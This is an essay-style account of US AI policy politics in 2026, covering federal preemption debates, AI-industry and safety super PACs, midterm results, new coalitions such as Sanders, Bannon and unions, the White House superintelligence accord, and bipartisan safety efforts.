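The FRONTIER Act, proposed by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and accept outside reviews. In exchange, states would have lost the power to add their own requirements on these subjects. After the Democrats won the House, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" instead, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If a federal law required an audit every two years and Illinois required one every year,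 the original clause would cancel the Illinois rule, while a floor would let it stand. Courts would find it harder to decide whether a state law requiring fewer but stricter audits met the floor.

The two sides had swapped arguments. Investors who complain about central planning wanted a single federal rule, while people who want a worldwide treaty defended letting each state make its own. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, Keith (2026) reports a debate at which Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy". Max More had made much the same argument for experiment over a single plan. Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied to Fiefia that inconsistent rules cost small businesses the most.

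Schruers has a point about superintelligence, which Yudkowsky's rule would assign to a level far above the states. Fiefia partly agreed, suggesting that Washington should handle catastrophic risks while states keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. Safety advocates mostly defend state laws on frontier AI because Congress has passed nothing to replace them. If Congress passed a strong law, there would be little case for also having fifty weaker state laws.

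### The super PACs

Andreessen, Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, provided most of the early money for Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that began in August 2025. Super PACs are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The network raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. Its stated aim is a national framework for AI in place of state laws. Meta started its own super PAC to oppose state regulation.

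Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican one, founded Public First to support candidates who want stricter AI rules. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the group raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. David Sacks had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, and the donations were stronger evidence for that charge than the company's support for SB 53. Whatever Anthropic's motives, voters who supported Public First's candidates were relying on an AI company to fund efforts to restrain its competitors.

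Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. One advertisement linked him to Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency executive who had funded effective altruist causes. Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections* found the claim inaccurate, though some effective altruists had given Bores money. An advertisement for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, praised him as a "Trump conservative" and did not mention AI.

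Bores lost in June, although Public First had spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future had spent $8 million opposing him. But Leading the Future also lost a planned gift of $25 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Brockman withdrew the gift because OpenAI's employees objected so strongly.

### The November results

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. The table gives some of the contests that AI groups entered.

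| Contest | What the groups did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, and Public First supported him | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future and an allied group spent $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | Graham lost |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future supported Aaron Flint, a Republican, and Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint lost |
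| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th district | Public First supported Manny Rutinel, a Democrat who helped write the state's AI law | Rutinel won |
| California, House seat of Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat | Guardrails Alliance opposed Gomez | Gomez lost |

Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded in June to oppose the industry's groups, helped unseat a sitting Democrat. Public First's Republican candidates did less well than its Democratic ones.

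Of Leading the Future's 48 candidates, 41 (85%) won, compared with 10 of Public First's 17 (59%). These figures make Leading the Future look more successful than it was, because it supported many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted only competitive races and found that crypto and AI groups had lost nine of the first twelve to be decided. But the crypto industry's main super PAC alone spent $166 million, so White's count measures crypto's failure better than AI's. The AI groups mostly stopped spending after the primaries. Only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election, according to an Intercept analysis reported in HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

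Carson called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." Two-thirds of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and 56% said AI and data centers were crucial or a major factor in their choice, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. But the second question combined data centers with AI, so it doesn't distinguish fear of extinction from fear of higher electricity bills. Republicans also lost all over the country, including in races without AI-related spending. Graham's defeat in a state that Trump had won by 18 points shows that the industry's money could not save her candidacy, but it doesn't show that the money caused her loss.

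The industry also could not rely on the winning candidates it had supported. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then endorsed state AI laws that the group's donors oppose.

### New allies and what they want

On 15 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. Both warned that AI might be catastrophic and that AI companies had too much power. Senator Elizabeth Warren endorsed a pause on advanced AI the next day, according to *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026).

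Bannon agrees with safety advocates about the danger but not about China. In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), he calls for regulating American AI without halting it and for cutting China off entirely from American technology. This would give American officials time to create something like the Atomic Energy Commission. He also wants American AI companies to expel their Chinese employees. His plan would exclude China, the partner MIRI's treaty most needs. It also conflicts with the preference for open immigration common among Scott Alexander's readers. Many of the expelled researchers would presumably continue their work in China, beyond the reach of American regulators.

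Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, has gone further than most Democrats in seeking to regulate AI. In 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed barring companies from releasing an advanced AI until they had taken part in a federal testing program. Another of their bills would ban companion chatbots for minors. Hawley's reasons include opposition to transhumanism, which the Extropians promoted. In a speech that September he called it incompatible with American ideals, and Bannon's show has employed an editor to report on it as a threat. Such conservatives can support Yudkowsky's proposed halt to AI development, but they would probably want to ban the human enhancement he hopes to pursue during it.

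Labor unions want to protect jobs and working conditions. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, opposed the June draft because it would stop states from keeping "working people safe". MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws* reports that Carson also opposed it, in a statement for his group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Unions and safety advocates can work together easily while both are defending state powers, but they would find it harder to write a law together. The Teamsters have campaigned to require human operators in self-driving trucks, whereas MIRI's draft treaty would not restrict self-driving vehicles. An economist who favors free markets would rather help the drivers find other work than keep them in trucks that can drive themselves.

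Child-safety groups want companies to keep children away from chatbots that flirt with them or encourage self-harm. A developer cannot exclude children without finding out who is a child, so adults may have to prove their age too, and give up some of the anonymity that the cypherpunks wanted. Schruers pointed out that some states require age checks while also restricting the personal data a company may keep, which makes it hard to obey both rules.

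Opponents of data centers have had the most success at the ballot box. On election day 43 cities voted to restrict construction. Residents object to the noise, the water use and the cost of electricity, and many would object to a warehouse for the same reasons. People like Zvi Mowshowitz usually deplore such local vetoes because they also block housing and power lines. A local ban also does little about superintelligence, since the company can build in the next county. Enough bans could make computing power scarcer and more expensive. But they could also scatter chips across more willing countries, making it harder for governments to track them, which advocates of a treaty need governments to do.

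### Should the movement broaden?

In spring 2026 the newsletter Transformer published *The AI safety movement needs normies*, which argues for welcoming all these allies. The article opens with a March protest outside Anthropic's office that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. It blames the small turnout on a movement that had preferred private meetings with officials to public campaigns. It also cites a 2025 poll in which extinction came last among worries about AI in every demographic group.

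Alex McCoy, who organizes the left for a group called Humans First, argues in the article that safety advocates will never match the industry's money and need allies with votes. He expects Congress to pass something eventually, and says the law will reflect the views of whoever took part. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that publicizes the risk of extinction, wants to approach parents and people who live near data centers through their own concerns, which he calls "side roads" to the destination.

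Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, fears that the movement would never reach its goal. Measures that attract crowds, such as bans on data centers, are not always good policy, and legislators might satisfy the crowds without addressing the risk of extinction. He also fears that advocates would use up their two best assets, the credibility of experts and the vague goodwill of most voters. Sherman's career illustrates this second danger. The Center for AI Safety parted with him about two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the language.

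In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the advice to campaign on job losses or water use while privately worrying about something else. They think this is dishonest and that people notice. Their meeting with Sanders at MIRI's office in February is consistent with that view, because a union can support a halt to save jobs without Yudkowsky pretending that jobs are his reason.

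That April, LessWrong reader Kuperman (2026) replied to Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* with *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, asking how anyone expected to get such a law without a political movement. He thought many people on the site were waiting for politicians to recognize the danger by themselves, and he pointed to popular policies that Congress had neglected. Most Americans have supported legal marijuana since 2013, and more have opposed than supported the embargo on Cuba since 1999, yet the federal marijuana ban and the embargo remain. The Environmental Protection Agency banned the main remaining type of asbestos only in 2024. Kuperman concluded that politicians act when an issue threatens their seats, and he recommended drafting Dustin Moskovitz, a cofounder of Facebook and major funder of AI safety, to run for president.

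One commenter asked whom he was arguing against, since MIRI and others were already lobbying and readers had already urged donations to Bores. Another compared two plans. Plan A has a 10% chance of persuading whoever becomes president to accept a treaty, and Plan B a 1% chance of electing a president who already wants one. The commenter preferred A. Kuperman answered that people could do both. If the plans do not interfere with each other, the chance of success is then

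0.01 + 0.99 × 0.10 = 0.109, or 10.9%.

Plan B adds less than one percentage point, so it is worthwhile only if it takes few resources or makes Plan A more likely to succeed. Kuperman claimed it would help Plan A, because politicians would notice a candidate who won votes on the issue. He did not mention that, in his marijuana example, many states legalized the drug while Congress did nothing, which is a reason for safety advocates to care about preemption.

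Later events partly support each side. Many winning Democrats had campaigned against data centers, and their plans for the new Congress include investigations of surveillance and of Nvidia's sales to China. Leicht might have predicted that. But according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan's revised bill would also require disclosures and audits when AI helps to build its successors with little human involvement, which few voters were asking for. A wider movement elected the majority, but specialists in catastrophic risk may still have influenced the details.

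### The White House accord

Trump's administration has not consistently opposed oversight. In May 2026 officials alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos model considered making companies obtain clearance before releasing such models. National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* reports that Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the idea to review by the FDA, an agency Max More had criticized years earlier. In June Trump chose a voluntary version. In September, after Dario Amodei called for a slower pace, Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president.

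Two weeks later, on 29 September, he signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and with Brockman of OpenAI. In the one-page accord, each company promises to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and stop those models from entering other computer systems. Each also promises to have an internal team check these controls, hire an outside auditor and make an independent board committee responsible for the results. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon among those who attended without signing.

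Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It sets no limit on training and no standard that an auditor must apply. Its duties resemble those of the Illinois law, but without the fines or the required public report. Libertarians would have little reason to object to it, and advocates of a halt would find almost nothing in it to support. Its main value may be as a precedent, since the text leaves room for its measures to become law.

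In October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" of senior officials, which is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about early February 2027. Its members met the companies on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of each board committee by the end of January. It will be much harder to judge the quality of the audits than to check whether the companies meet these deadlines.

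### Where the two camps break down

Some of the most persistent advocates of safety laws are Republicans. Obernolte has a graduate degree in AI, voted against certifying Biden's election and has Trump's endorsement. Fiefia proposed that Utah require large developers to publish safety plans. The White House told the state senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in a Republican primary in June with 69.5% of the vote. He plans to introduce the bill again.

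The industry is divided too. Musk endorsed Amodei's call for a slower pace, but he also spent more than $445 million on the elections, much of it to help Republicans, whose president rejected a slowdown. Brockman funded Leading the Future and signed an accord that promises outside audits. Leading the Future has an arm for Democrats, and it angered the White House by hiring a strategist who had worked for Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, says both large developers and safety advocates support disclosure and independent audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). They disagree more about whether the states may go further.

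These exceptions matter because neither party can pass a law alone. Democrats will have 56 seats in the Senate, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so they must persuade at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoes the bill and every member votes, they will need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, including at least eleven Republicans in the Senate and about thirty in the House. In November, Republicans and Democrats in the House formed an AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members.
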